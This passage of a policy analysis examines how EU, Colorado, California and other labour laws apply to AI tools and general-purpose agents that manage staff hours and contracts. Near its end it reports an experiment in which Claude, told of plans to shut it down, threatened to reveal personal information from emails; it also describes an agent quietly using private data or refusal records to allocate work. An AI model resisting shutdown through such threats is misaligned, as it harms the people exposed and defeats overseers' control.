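Either the ranking is much more accurate than that, or the managers are missing mistakes. With an error rate of 1%, the chance rises to about 13%, so a record of no changes would prove little. The employer also needs an estimate of the error rate, perhaps from a second reviewer who assesses a sample of workers without seeing the ranking.

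A high rate of changes to the list would also be inconclusive. A manager might replace names to protect friends or to avoid arguing with the most outspoken people on it. Comparing the manager's reasons with the files would take longer than counting changes, but it would show which changes were corrections and which were favours.

The EU's approach is safer than California's as long as nobody knows how well human reviews work. It requires human oversight but keeps the other duties, such as testing the model, in case the oversight fails. However, even a company with excellent reviewers gets no relief from those duties. Legislators could offer some relief to companies that show their reviewers find mistakes, not just that they sign off on decisions.

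### Who applies the test

All three laws initially leave the judgment about influence to a company with an interest in the answer. In the EU, the provider decides whether its system qualifies for the filter. The provider must record the system's purpose, why the system is on the high-risk list, which condition applies and why the system does not profile anyone. It must also register the system in an EU database. The Commission encourages employers to check the database before they buy.

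The 2026 amendments to the AI Act kept this registration but made it lighter. The original proposal aimed to reduce the registration burden for such systems, according to IPEX, a platform on which European parliaments exchange documents. In the final regulation, the European Union deleted two of the items that providers had to enter, while describing registration as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". Providers must still write the full assessment before they sell the system, and national authorities can ask for it. The filter rules give workers and unions no such right, so they depend largely on the shortened public entry for what they can learn from the EU.

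The duty to register under the filter also has a gap, because it applies only to systems that are on the high-risk list but exempt, not to those that their providers consider outside the list. The attendance report described earlier would therefore need an entry, but the parcel tracker would not. A vendor with a borderline product can avoid registration by arguing that the product was never on the list.

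This makes a missing entry hard to interpret. If a union searches the database for the program that ranked its members and finds nothing, the provider may believe that the program is not AI, or that its purpose is not a listed one. It may have sold the program before the rules applied, or it may be breaking the law. Counting missing entries would not show how many providers had broken the rules, because nobody knows how many had to register.

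Authorities can investigate a classification, order the provider to correct it, and impose penalties if the provider misclassified a system to circumvent the rules. A provider with a plausible written argument would probably have to fix its system before it faced a fine. This is fair while the guidelines are still a draft, but it does little to discourage optimistic classifications.

American employers have to record even less. Colorado's bill does not expressly require employers to write down why they consider a tool too trivial to fall under the law. California's employers likewise judge for themselves whether their managers' review is adequate. Individual requests from workers are unlikely to be much of a check. Argento and colleagues report that Californian employers have so far received few requests from their workers under the state's privacy law, although the new rights may change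 that.

Public enforcement may also be limited at first. For the 2026–27 budget year, the Colorado General Assembly gave the state's Department of Law $46,190 to implement the new law, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post. That is not much for a law that covers employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, education and public services, even though the law applies for only half of that year and the department can draw on its existing staff.

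Letting companies classify their own tools has practical advantages. A vendor knows what its system does, and an authority that had to approve every scheduling and appraisal program in advance would need many more staff and delay harmless products. The EU has already had to postpone its high-risk duties, partly because national supervisors were not ready.

Self-classification would be easier to check if companies also had to record when they decide that a tool is not covered. A law could require anyone who uses software to rank, score or flag workers for dismissal to keep a one-page explanation of why the tool is not covered, along with the number of names that managers changed. Inspectors could then compare this record with the company's claim that a person made the decision. Limiting the duty to dismissals would spare employers that use software only for minor changes, such as moving a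 lunch break.

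## General-purpose agents and the test of intended purpose

A vendor of software that ranks warehouse workers knows how customers will use it, so the vendor can work out its legal duties before the first sale. This is much harder for the vendor of a general-purpose agent, an AI system that plans and carries out many kinds of task at a user's request, using tools such as email, calendars and spreadsheets. One customer may use the agent to book flights and another to decide who works on Saturday.

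### One instruction about labour cost

Suppose a shop with ten staff, all on $18 an hour, normally takes $20,000 a week. The manager tells an office agent to keep labour cost within 18% of sales, which allows $3,600 a week in wages, or 200 hours. In September the agent reads the till records and forecasts that sales will fall to $18,000 a week. The limit then allows $3,240, or 180 hours, so the agent cuts 20 hours a week from the rota.

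When someone is ill, the agent messages colleagues to find a replacement and records who declines. By December it has offered eight replacement shifts to each of the three workers on fixed-term contracts. One of them, who goes to evening classes, has declined six. All three contracts end that month, and the agent drafts a note to the manager recommending that this worker's contract be allowed to lapse. That would free 20 hours a week, enough to restore the hours colleagues lost in September.

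The manager asked only about labour cost, and most of the steps look like office work.

| Step | What it resembles | Position under the EU draft guidelines if a system did nothing else |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast sales | Budgeting | Not a listed use |
| Redraw the rota from staff availability | Scheduling | Covered only if it significantly changes someone's regular hours |
| Message staff to fill gaps | Correspondence | Probably not a listed use |
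| Record who declines | Record-keeping | Possibly exempt, if the system only compiles entries |
| List contracts about to end | A calendar reminder | Exempt |
| Recommend whom not to renew | Drafting | High-risk, if the provider intended this use |

The recommendation is the exception, since a system sold to advise on whose contract to end would clearly be high-risk. But the agent could get nearly the same result without recommending anything. It could write a note that only puts a reminder of when three named workers' contracts end next to a record of how many offers each declined. Many managers would then choose the same worker.

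### Why a fixed purpose may not fit

The AI Act sorts systems by their intended purpose, which is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents, including the context and conditions of use. The provider must assess this before putting the system on the market, and a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it.

The customer chooses what to use an agent for after the sale, one request at a time, and the agent chooses the steps. The agent can combine tasks that the law exempts into a function that the law covers, and there may be no single record of everything it did. If that is right, classifying tools by use does not work for agents, because nobody can say what the use is when the law requires it to be stated.

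Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) make a broader version of this argument in *Regulating AI Agents*. They say the AI Act rests on tacit assumptions that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that responsibility divides neatly between the companies involved. They argue that these assumptions may hold for conventional AI but become "brittle" for systems that act and adapt on their own.

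*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists adaptation among the features that distinguish agents, meaning that an agent evaluates the results of its actions and adjusts its plan. This could matter even in a small shop. If a student refuses six shifts, the shop's agent might stop offering the student work because other people accept more often. The agent would then be allocating work based on personal behaviour, which the EU treats as high-risk, although neither the vendor nor the manager chose that rule.

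Both papers conclude that agents generally meet the Act's definition of an AI system, so agents avoid the difficulty, described earlier, that much scheduling software is too simple to count as AI. But an agent could write a ten-line program that offers shifts each Monday in order of past acceptances, and the shop could then run that program without the agent. The exclusion for simple software covers rules written by people. Since an AI system wrote this rule, a regulator would have to decide whether the exclusion still applies.

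### The EU's presumption

Under its draft guidelines, the European Commission presumes that a system's intended purpose includes high-risk uses if the provider presents it as broadly applicable across many contexts and functions, and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses. An agent sold "for any office task" would therefore be high-risk from the start, even if its vendor never considered that it could be used to set workers' rotas.

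A vendor can avoid the high-risk classification by excluding high-risk uses, but a sentence in the terms of service is not enough if the vendor's presentation, examples or product positioning "effectively provides for or promotes" them. The European Commission wants providers to describe any limits clearly, concretely and coherently in all their materials. The exclusion fails if the terms forbid employment decisions but an advertisement shows a café owner telling the agent to sort out next week's staffing.

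Gardhouse and colleagues welcome this as a much-needed clarification, because it was unsettled whether authorities could consider how customers actually use an agent rather than only the provider's stated purpose. However, they summarise the rule more strictly than its text seems to support. They say a mere disclaimer does not help if the provider's materials indicate that high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. In the draft itself, foreseeability matters mainly when a provider has set no consistent limits. A provider defeats its own exclusion by promoting or providing for the excluded use.

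The difference could decide the shop's case. Anyone can foresee that a shop manager will ask an office agent about staffing, so if foreseeability were enough, hardly any general-purpose agent could stay out of the high-risk tier. Under the draft's wording, a vendor can probably keep its agent out of that tier by mentioning staffing only to forbid it. The Act also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as falling outside the intended purpose, so a use cannot become intended just because the vendor should have expected it.

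Some cases will be hard to decide even on the narrower reading. Suppose the vendor runs an online gallery where customers share instructions, and one of the most popular sets is for drawing up a weekly rota. The vendor did not write those instructions and its terms forbid using the product this way, but the gallery helps to sell it. An authority could reasonably see hosting the instructions as promotion.

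Because the guidelines are not binding, a vendor could interpret its own exclusion more generously. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* advises that a classification that contradicts the guidelines would need documented reasons.

### Will vendors exclude employment?

The presumption gives vendors a strong incentive to write exclusions, because it applies to all the listed uses, including employment, credit scoring, school admissions and asylum applications. A vendor that excluded nothing would have to prepare its agent for all of them.

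Nannini and colleagues, writing before the draft guidelines appeared, describe the choice in similar terms. A company that cannot predict how customers will use its agent platform can restrict the intended purpose by contract and by technical means, or design for the most demanding tier it can foresee. If it does neither, it may take on a provider's obligations, or at least a duty to assist, when a customer puts the platform to a high-risk use.

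Restricting the purpose will be much cheaper for most vendors. Vendors that want to sell to personnel departments could offer a separate edition with the testing and documentation that high-risk status requires. Large employers would probably buy it. A shop with ten staff would be more likely to keep the general edition, which it already uses for invoices, and ignore the exclusion or never read it.

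Even then, the presumption would have some use, because vendors would have to stop advertising general-purpose agents for managing staff, and customers would get a warning. The warning needs to be specific, because a manager who reads "do not use for employment decisions" may not realise that setting a rota can be one. An exclusion that listed rotas, shift offers and contract renewals would come closer to the concrete description the Commission wants.

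A vendor could also enforce its exclusion, for example by having the agent refuse to rank employees. The draft may not require this, because it focuses on how the provider describes the limits. Refusals would also be difficult to design. A block on phrases such as "whom should I dismiss" would not stop the instruction about labour cost, which mentions no employee. Blocking all discussion of staff would prevent useful and harmless work, such as making a notice about holiday dates easier to read.

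The postponed start date and the exemption for products already on sale may delay the incentive to exclude. But vendors often replace the model an agent runs on, and a new model might well count as a design change that ends the exemption. An agent could therefore lose the exemption much sooner than a scheduling program that stays the same for years.

### Judging the steps together

The European Commission's draft extends its rule on systems with joint outputs to agents that coordinate "through linked actions", provided that the actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. The rule could therefore cover an agent even if its vendor argues that it only forecasts, schedules, sends messages and keeps notes, none of which is high-risk alone.

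If the vendor sold the agent to manage a shop's staff, all its steps would count as one high-risk system. A function can stay outside that system only if it is separable and does not feed into the decision about an individual. A spell-checker for the agent's messages would meet both conditions, but the record of declined offers would not, because the note about renewals depends on it.

Adding the steps together is a good answer to a vendor that splits up a product to avoid the law. It is less useful when the agent itself combines the steps, because the rule still requires an intended high-risk purpose. If the vendor has consistently excluded employment uses, the linked actions in the shop serve a purpose that the vendor did not intend, even when they are assessed together.

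Another passage in the draft looks stricter. It denies the filter, the exemption for minor tasks, to any listed system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", with no condition about influence. Taken literally, this clause would make an agent sold to recruiters only for filing CVs high-risk because it is an agent, while an ordinary program that did the same filing would be exempt.

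The European Commission probably did not intend that. The passage cites an earlier paragraph, but that paragraph is about the meaning of "natural persons". The Commission presumably meant to cite the rule on linked systems, which does have a condition. On either reading, the passage only removes an exemption from systems that are already on the high-risk list, so it cannot put the shop's agent on the list if the vendor has kept it off.

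### When the shop becomes the provider

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company takes on the provider's obligations if it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk. On paper, this closes the gap in responsibility, because the vendor is responsible if it left the purpose open, and the customer is responsible if it used the agent for a purpose that the vendor had excluded.

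One sentence from a manager may not change a system's intended purpose. The Act defines that purpose by the provider's documents, and the shop has written none. The Act also has a separate term, misuse, for use outside the intended purpose, which suggests that not every unauthorised use creates a new purpose. However, the manager's standing instruction governs the agent's work for months. A retail chain that wrote detailed instructions on rotas and gave the agent to 300 store managers would have a much weaker case that it had not changed the intended purpose. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle when instructions change a system's intended purpose.

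If the manager's instruction does not change the purpose, nobody has the high-risk duties. The vendor's terms excluded the use, and the shop has only broken those terms. The worker would still have whatever protection employment and data protection law provide.

If the instruction does change the purpose, the shop faces duties written for software companies. Nannini and colleagues list seven main technical standards for providers, on quality management, risk management, oversight and record-keeping, accuracy, data quality, cybersecurity and bias. The European Parliamentary Research Service lists only the quality management standard as published, and that one is not enough by itself because the standards depend on one another. Even with all seven, the shop could not describe the data used to develop a model it has never seen. The legal advice alone would probably cost more than the $360 in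 wages that the agent saved in its first week.

The 2026 amendments to the Act require the vendor to help in some cases. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that when a customer becomes the provider, the original provider must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give targeted access for testing. But these duties do not apply if the original provider has "clearly specified" that customers should not adapt its system for a high-risk use.

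An exclusion can therefore keep the agent out of the high-risk tier and, if the shop ignores the exclusion, spare the vendor from having to help the shop comply. A vendor should not have to open its systems to every customer that breaks its terms, but without that help the shop would have the provider's duties and lack the information it needs to meet them. Gardhouse and colleagues note that model developers usually have more technical expertise and resources, while the businesses that use a system know more about the setting. The shop's manager could find out about the evening classes, for example, but could not test how the agent weighs a declined offer.

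One could defend Article 25 as a deterrent for employers who know about it. A small employer that cannot test an agent perhaps should not let it manage people, and it can still draw up the rota by hand or buy a scheduling product that its vendor has tested. The rule also seems reasonable for the retail chain, which has lawyers and technical staff and can test one set of instructions for all its stores. However, the shop's manager, who typed a sentence about labour cost, is unlikely to suspect that this could make the shop a provider of high-risk AI, so the rule is unlikely to deter the shop.

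### Colorado's exemption for conversational tools

Colorado handles general-purpose tools almost the other way round. The Colorado General Assembly excluded from automated decision-making technology (ADMT) any technology that communicates with people in natural language to give information, make recommendations, answer questions or generate other content. The exclusion has two conditions:

- Nobody has contracted, advertised, marketed, configured or intended the technology for use in a covered decision.
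- An acceptable use policy forbids the use of its content in such decisions.

The exemption was evidently written with chatbots in mind, but agents also take actions. The same tool that drafts the note about renewals can remove someone's Friday shift from the rota and message a colleague to offer them the shift. A worker could argue that such a tool no longer exists for the purpose of generating content. But the exemption applies to a technology as a whole, and the bill does not explain how to treat one that both generates content and takes actions.

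The first condition is also hard to apply because it refers to use intended "by a person", which is not limited to the vendor and so includes the manager. If the manager asked the agent whom to keep on, the manager intended to use it in a covered decision, and the exemption would be lost. If the agent produced the note without being asked, the manager might not have intended that use until reading it.

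A vendor or employer could object that this reading gives the exemption little effect. Colorado's duties arise only when someone uses a tool to influence a covered decision. If any such use cancelled the exemption, it would mainly protect people who had no duties anyway. On that view, the conditions must concern how the vendor supplies the tool, and a customer's breach of the policy does not cancel the exemption.

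The vendor's reading has a worse consequence, however, because the agent would not be ADMT at all. The shop would owe the worker no notice, explanation or human review, even if the note led to their dismissal. A policy against using the agent for such decisions would exempt a manager who broke it from the duties that apply to everyone else. The legislature is unlikely to have wanted that, and a court could use the words "by a person" to avoid it. Until a court or the attorney general settles the point, employers can choose the reading that suits them.

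Even if the law covers the shop's use, the exclusion reduces what the worker can learn. A vendor has to give employers documentation only if it marketed, configured, sold or licensed its tool for covered decisions. The shop must then name the tool's developer and describe the personal data it used, but only as far as the vendor has supplied the necessary information. If the vendor didn't have to provide documentation, the shop may have little to tell the worker.

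Colorado's counterpart to Article 25 can treat someone who deliberately changes a tool's use so that it becomes covered as a developer, with a developer's duties. But the Colorado General Assembly exempted companies that develop and use a tool internally without making it available to others for covered decisions. The shop would therefore have an employer's duties but not a developer's. This is much more realistic for a business of its size than the EU's approach, though nobody would have to document how the agent works when it manages staff.

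The bill divides legal responsibility for discrimination in the same way. A vendor is not liable under the bill if an employer used the tool in a way the vendor did not intend, document, market, configure or contract for. The employer remains liable for its own acts. If the agent's record of declined offers counted against people with disabilities, a worker could still sue the shop under the state's discrimination law.

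### The same agent under three laws

In the EU and Colorado, the result depends heavily on how the vendor describes the agent.

| How the vendor presents the agent | EU draft guidelines | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| For any office task, with no exclusions | High-risk when sold, with the vendor as provider | Not exempt, because no policy forbids covered decisions |
| The terms exclude employment decisions, but an advertisement shows the agent choosing whose contract to renew | High-risk, because the advertisement undermines the exclusion | Not exempt, because the vendor advertises the use |
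| All materials exclude rotas, shift offers and contract renewals | Not high-risk when sold, but the shop may become the provider | Exempt on the vendor's reading, but not if the manager's intention counts |

In the EU, a vendor that says nothing about employment has to meet the high-risk requirements before it sells the agent. In Colorado, the vendor loses its exemption, but this has no effect until an employer uses the agent in a way that materially influences a covered decision, and most of the duties then fall on the employer.

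California's rules probably do not apply to this shop, because its sales of about $1 million a year are far below their revenue threshold. If the shop belonged to a large chain, the rules would cover an agent that changes the rota without anyone's approval, because it replaces the manager's judgment. They would not cover the note about renewals if the manager reviewed it properly. California's test suits agents better than the other two in one respect, because it depends on how the employer uses the tool rather than how the vendor describes it.

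### Who has the record

The student whose contract lapses might ask why. The manager's instruction is in a chat history, the forecast in a temporary file, the rota in the scheduling program, the offers and refusals in a messaging app, and the note in a document folder. The vendor may have a log of the agent's actions but cannot tell that the people in it are employees. The manager could honestly answer that the shop needed to save hours, without remembering that the instruction in September led to the record of refusals.

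High-risk status would help, because the AI Act requires such systems to keep logs. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. But these requirements apply only after someone has classified the agent as high-risk. In the shop, an inspector would need the log to discover that the agent had been managing people, but there might be no duty to keep one because the vendor had classified the agent as an office tool. Strict logging rules give vendors another reason to exclude employment from an agent's intended purpose.

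An employer could solve much of this cheaply by keeping the instruction with a list of every action that affected a named worker. In the student's case, the record would contain one instruction, a change of hours, eight offers, six refusals and a note. Colorado's record-keeping duty might require such a list, but only for decisions the law covers.

### Agents that have run a shop

Gardhouse and colleagues describe the best-known trial of an agent running a business, in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine in its office in 2025. Claude had to choose stock, set prices, manage the inventory and make a profit. It found suppliers and responded to what employees wanted, but lost money over the month-long trial. It repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to people who asked for them. At one point it proposed to deliver products in person,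 wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

Anthropic repeated the trial later that year with better models and oversight tools, and a second agent that acted as chief executive. Results improved substantially in the company's own offices, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

Neither trial shows how an agent would manage employees, because the people involved were customers and the chief executive supervised another agent. The models also date from 2025, so their mistakes are a poor guide to what newer agents get wrong. The trials are more useful as evidence of how an agent turns a broad goal into particular decisions. Nobody told the agent to sell metal cubes at a loss, just as nobody in the example told the office agent to keep a record of refusals. Describing the product in advance as "an agent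 that runs a vending machine" would have been accurate, but people could have predicted very little of what it did from that description.

The comparison between the two sites is also relevant to testing. The system did well where its developer worked and badly in an office full of journalists, who had reason to see what they could get out of it. Shop staff would also have reason to manipulate the agent. If they learned that it recorded refusals, they might accept every offer and then call in sick, and the record would no longer show who was reliable.

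Gardhouse and colleagues also recount an Anthropic experiment in a simulated company, where Claude had access to internal emails and a broad goal such as promoting American industry. It learned from the emails that managers planned to shut it down, and threatened to reveal personal information it had found in them. The researchers built that situation artificially, so the experiment does not show how often agents behave this way. A more ordinary risk for employers is that an agent with access to a manager's mailbox may find out who is ill, pregnant or organising a union, and could use this when it predicts who will accept a shift. An inspector who looked only at the scheduling data would not detect this use.

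More reliable agents would not make classification easier. A manager who has to check every step will notice when the agent starts keeping a list of refusals. If the agent rarely makes mistakes, the manager has less reason to look, and will probably hand over more of the work.

### Repairing the tiers

The two legal papers differ on how much has to change. Nannini and colleagues regard the Act's silence on agents as deliberate, because it regulates AI systems and not particular designs. They see no contradiction in the fact that an agent that screens CVs may have very different duties from one that summarises meetings, even if both use the same technology. They advise providers to make an exhaustive inventory of what an agent does, which systems it connects to, what data it handles and whom it affects. Gardhouse and colleagues think policymakers need to change course soon. They object to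 rules built around a product at the point of sale, and to inspections that happen only occasionally.

The Act's procedure for updates would not help much. The European Commission reviews the list of high-risk uses every year and can add new ones, but managing workers is already on the list. The Act lacks a way to recognise this use when the agent doing it is described as something else.

High-risk status would also leave open how to judge whether a rota is accurate. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, and Gardhouse and colleagues point out that accuracy presupposes a correct answer. The shop could compare the $18,000 forecast with actual sales, but it could not test the rota in a similar way, because many different rotas would meet the 18% limit, and they would take hours from different people. Gardhouse and colleagues consider robustness, the ability to cope with errors and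 unexpected situations, a better fit for agents, though hard to achieve.

Nannini and colleagues suggest a more practical approach, classifying an agent's actions while it works. Each action would belong to a type of decision, each type to a business process, and each process to a field such as employment. If the agent proposed to remove a named worker's Friday shift, a check outside the model would detect a change to someone's hours and ask a person to approve it. The vendor would only have to detect changes to a rota, not predict the instruction about labour cost.

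Restricting access would be simpler still. Nannini and colleagues give the example of an email assistant that needs permission to read messages but not to send or delete them. The shop could let its agent read the till records and the rota without letting it change the rota or contact staff. The manager would then have to cut the hours and would at least see whose they were. However, an agent with read-only access could still draft the note about renewals.

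Both measures work best when the agent uses software that is clearly for managing staff. Many small shops keep their rota in a spreadsheet instead. A check for changes to working hours may miss one there, because the file contains only names, days and numbers and could just as easily be a list of deliveries.

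## Rules that attach to the effect on workers instead of the tool's use

If a legal duty begins when a worker's hours change, nobody has to decide whether a spreadsheet counts as a rota. The change shows up in the payroll in the same way whether the manager used a pencil, a scheduling program or an AI agent. Governments have tried several kinds of rule that depend less on what a tool is sold for. Some laws make employers pay for late schedule changes, while others cover all automated management of one group of workers or treat software as a safety risk. Researchers and unions also want workers to have stronger rights to information and bargaining.

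### Fair Workweek laws

Between 2015 and 2023, several American cities and one state adopted Fair Workweek laws, also known as predictive scheduling laws. Lynn, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Regulating Algorithmic Management*, summarise what they usually require of employers:

- a good-faith estimate of the schedule a worker can expect, including weekly hours
- notice of the actual rota, generally two weeks ahead
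- extra pay, called premium pay, for changes after that
- an offer of open shifts to current staff before the employer hires anyone new
- a break of at least 9 to 11 hours between shifts on consecutive days

The laws differ in whom they cover, but these duties apply whether a person or a program draws up the rota.

Suppose such a law sets premium pay at half the wages for any hours cancelled late. If the shop in the first example cancelled two of the assistant's eight-hour shifts with three days' notice, it would owe $144, which would reduce its savings from $288 to $144. If it left the same two shifts out of a rota published two weeks ahead, it would owe nothing. The assistant would have time to look for other work but would still lose $288. These laws therefore protect workers much more from late changes than from being given too few hours.

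The good-faith estimate comes closest to protecting the number of hours workers get, but it is hard to enforce. One regulator told Lynn and colleagues that she "never knew what to do with" the estimates, because the law did not say how far actual schedules could depart from them. Lynn and colleagues suggest measuring the share of schedules that deviate from the estimates and how often each worker is affected.

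A numerical limit could also catch a slow decline in hours. Suppose the estimate is 32 hours a week, and the employer must explain any twelve-week average more than a fifth below it. For the assistant who loses another half-hour every week, the average would fall past that limit in week 19, to 25.25 hours. The rule considered earlier, which compares each twelve weeks with the previous twelve, would not require an explanation until week 24. Comparing against the estimate catches the decline sooner because the estimate stays the same as the hours fall. An employer could still defeat the rule by issuing a lower estimate, unless it also had to justify the revision.

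Lynn and colleagues describe the results of earlier research on these laws as mixed for employers' compliance, workers' well-being and schedule stability. The slightly steadier hours of retail workers in Los Angeles, mentioned earlier, do not settle what effect the laws have, because retail and fast food differ in many ways besides the scheduling law.

### Why compliance software falls short

Compliance should be fairly easy to automate, since scheduling software already stores dates, hours and changes. Lynn and colleagues reviewed the websites of 38 scheduling products and found that 32 advertised help with labour law, and 23 of those mentioned specific Fair Workweek rules. They also interviewed 38 people between November 2022 and August 2023: eight regulators, six lawyers who defend employers, four worker advocates, seven managers and thirteen workers. Their four findings explain why the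 software often fails to deliver what the law intends.

**Turning the law into code.** Employers must offer open shifts to current staff before hiring, but hiring and scheduling are in different parts of the software. One lawyer said he and the vendors were unsure how to apply the rule. Some regulators kept their guidance vague on purpose because they feared employers would search detailed guidance for loopholes. Instructions also changed as they passed from lawyers to managers to programmers. Vendors had little financial reason to do better, since the laws cover only a few places and industries. One regulator doubted any software company would build a feature just for a place like Hoboken, though a lawyer knew of a vendor that had gained an advantage by adapting early.

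Most of the laws require a worker to consent to a last-minute shift before it starts. When a fast-food restaurant has a queue, a manager is unlikely to take someone off the tills to record that consent. Regulators saw managers choose whichever reason for a schedule change avoided premium pay, and one regulator saw managers tell staff not to count on the advance schedule. Workers bypassed the scheduling software too. One got a shift by going to the manager's office, though about 15 people had already applied for it.

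Schedules, timesheets and payroll data often disagreed, so investigators had to reconcile them by hand. Seattle's law requires an employer to speak one-on-one with the worker before claiming one exemption from premium pay, but regulators said the data often lacked evidence of steps like this. Some agencies have data analysts, but newer ones lack the staff and equipment to analyse what employers send them.

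One vendor's software made giving up premium pay the default, so workers had to decline the waiver before they saw the option to take the money. Dense legal wording could leave workers relying on their manager to tell them which button to press. Another program marked illegally short rest breaks with a small triangle, which a manager admitted she sometimes overlooked. Vendors also promised too much. A family-owned franchise that had sought software to help it comply was distraught to receive more violations than ever.

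The interviews cannot show how common these problems are. Only one regulator described the waiver screen and the franchise, and Lynn and colleagues did not interview any vendors, who might have explained the design differently. But both regulators and employers' lawyers complained about unclear rules and poor records, which is persuasive because the two groups usually oppose each other in these cases. The software also had some benefits. One lawyer had negotiated smaller settlements by showing that an employer had tried to comply electronically, and some regulators thought the records could expose managers who edited workers' time entries.

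Lynn and colleagues conclude that laws that regulate technology only as a product, such as the EU's AI Act, may not protect workers adequately. Their evidence also suggests that a scheduling law is harder to evade when an employer's duties depend on how many hours it paid for, because workers can compare the record with their wages. If the duties depend on why a shift changed or whether the worker agreed, managers have a reason to record whichever answer avoids them.

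### Rules for platform workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers automated management of people who work through digital platforms. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) estimates that there are about 43 million such workers. If a platform controls someone's work, the directive presumes that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Platforms must also explain how their automated systems judge workers' performance, and they must consult workers' representatives before changing those systems. Only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss someone.

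The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports that workers can get a human review of significant decisions and contest decisions that affect their working conditions. Platforms must also assess whether their systems risk causing accidents, psychological harm or physical strain, according to the law firm Hamilton Locke's *NSW Parliament passes WHS Digital Work System Duty*.

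These duties apply to automated systems, whether or not they use AI. A booking system like Deliveroo's might be too simple for the AI Act but would probably fall under the directive. It would not matter if a vendor had described the ranking as a tool for planning capacity.

For pay, the presumption of employment could matter more than the explanations. The courier whose earnings fell from $18 to $15 an hour lost money because the platform recruited more people, and an explanation of the algorithm would not restore those earnings. An employee may be entitled to a minimum wage. If the minimum were $16 for every logged-in hour, the platform would owe the courier another $8 for the eight-hour day and would have a reason to recruit fewer couriers. This works only if national law counts waiting as working time.

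The requirement for a human decision could prevent some mistaken deactivations, provided that the reviewer checks the case beforehand and does more than approve the algorithm's output. Simet and Bacciarelli report that in Human Rights Watch's Texas survey, nearly a third of platform workers said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared. Other platforms may have very different error rates, but a worker whose account is restored after three weeks has already lost three weeks' income.

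A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, which member states had to adopt by 2 December 2026. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so, according to a count by the news site EUobserver (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). About ten other countries had finished consultations or published work plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the directive. Germany had not published a draft law by late September (Eurofound, 2026, *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive*). Unions also warn that some governments plan to weaken existing labour laws (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*).

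It is therefore too early to know whether the directive improves anyone's hours or pay. Workers in the other countries are still covered by older laws, which can be powerful. Simet and Bacciarelli report that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for dismissing drivers through automated systems.

The directive's largest gap is that it does not protect people who work for ordinary employers. A courier who books slots through an app may get an explanation of how the app ranks people, while a shop assistant whose employer uses the same ranking software gets nothing from it. Applying the rules only to platforms avoids arguments about the software's purpose but starts new ones about which companies are platforms.

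### Software as a safety risk

The Australian state of New South Wales has added software to its workplace safety law. *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Act 2026 (Amendment Act)*, a summary by the state regulator SafeWork NSW, defines a digital work system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform". A business must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that allocating work through such a system does not put workers' health and safety at risk.

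The version of NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* that the lower house passed lists four risks that a business must consider: excessive workloads, unreasonable performance metrics, excessive monitoring and unlawful discrimination. Parliament later made important changes to the bill, according to the law firm Mallesons' *New AI related changes to NSW Work Health and Safety laws*, but the regulator's summary confirms that the Act still specifies risks to consider.

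The list covers overwork better than it covers lost hours. Suppose the ten-person shop cuts its rota from 200 hours to 180 because of a low forecast, but the usual 1,200 customers arrive. Staff must then serve 6.7 customers per hour worked instead of six, an 11% increase. The safety duty could protect those staff, but it is much less likely to help the colleague who lost ten hours' pay, unless a court accepts that insecure hours are themselves a risk to health.

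In a warehouse, the duty could apply before anyone receives a warning. If a limit on gaps between scans made people skip breaks or rush heavy lifts, the employer would have to deal with that risk, without anyone needing to identify a decision about a particular worker. But the Act is about health and safety, so an inspector might accept a rule that dismisses people after three flags, even if many of the flags are mistakes, as long as the work itself is safe.

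The definition covers the shop's labour-cost agent because it does not mention an intended purpose. A vendor's clause against employment uses would not change the shop's duty. The "reasonably practicable" standard also varies with the business, so a shop with ten staff would not have to test the agent as thoroughly as a national chain.

Unions will be able to check some of this themselves. Officials with safety permits can already inspect a system if they suspect a breach, and under the Act they can also require the business to help them. They must give at least 48 hours' notice and no more than 14 days'. The help matters because a printed rota does not show the settings that produced it. An article on LexBlog objects that officials might see unrelated information and use it in pay negotiations or industrial action. This concern is reasonable, and rules on what officials may copy or disclose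 could reduce it.

The main duties are not yet in force, although the Act received assent on 18 February 2026. SafeWork NSW's *Development of the Digital Work Systems Guidelines* explains that they can start no sooner than a month after the regulator publishes guidelines on union access, which must first go through three stages of consultation. The law firm Holding Redlich says that enforcement will probably begin with education, and that the regulator has committed to hiring about 20 inspectors who specialise in psychological risks and will also look at digital systems.

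Other parts of Australia may follow. In October 2026, a national review proposed new protections from AI and workplace surveillance, according to *Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks* (2026) by the ACTU, a trade union federation.

### The Oxford blueprint

A broader proposal would cover ordinary employees as well as platform workers. *Regulating AI at Work*, a University of Oxford policy paper by Adams-Prassl, sets out eight options for legislators.

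| Option | What it would require |
|---|---|
| 1. Limits on monitoring | No monitoring outside work, in private spaces or of talks with worker representatives, and none to manipulate workers or predict whether they will use their rights |
| 2. Narrower legal grounds | The system must be proportionate and necessary for the employment contract, a legal obligation or someone's vital interests |
| 3. Disclosure | Employers tell applicants and workers which systems they use, what data goes in and how the output affects people |
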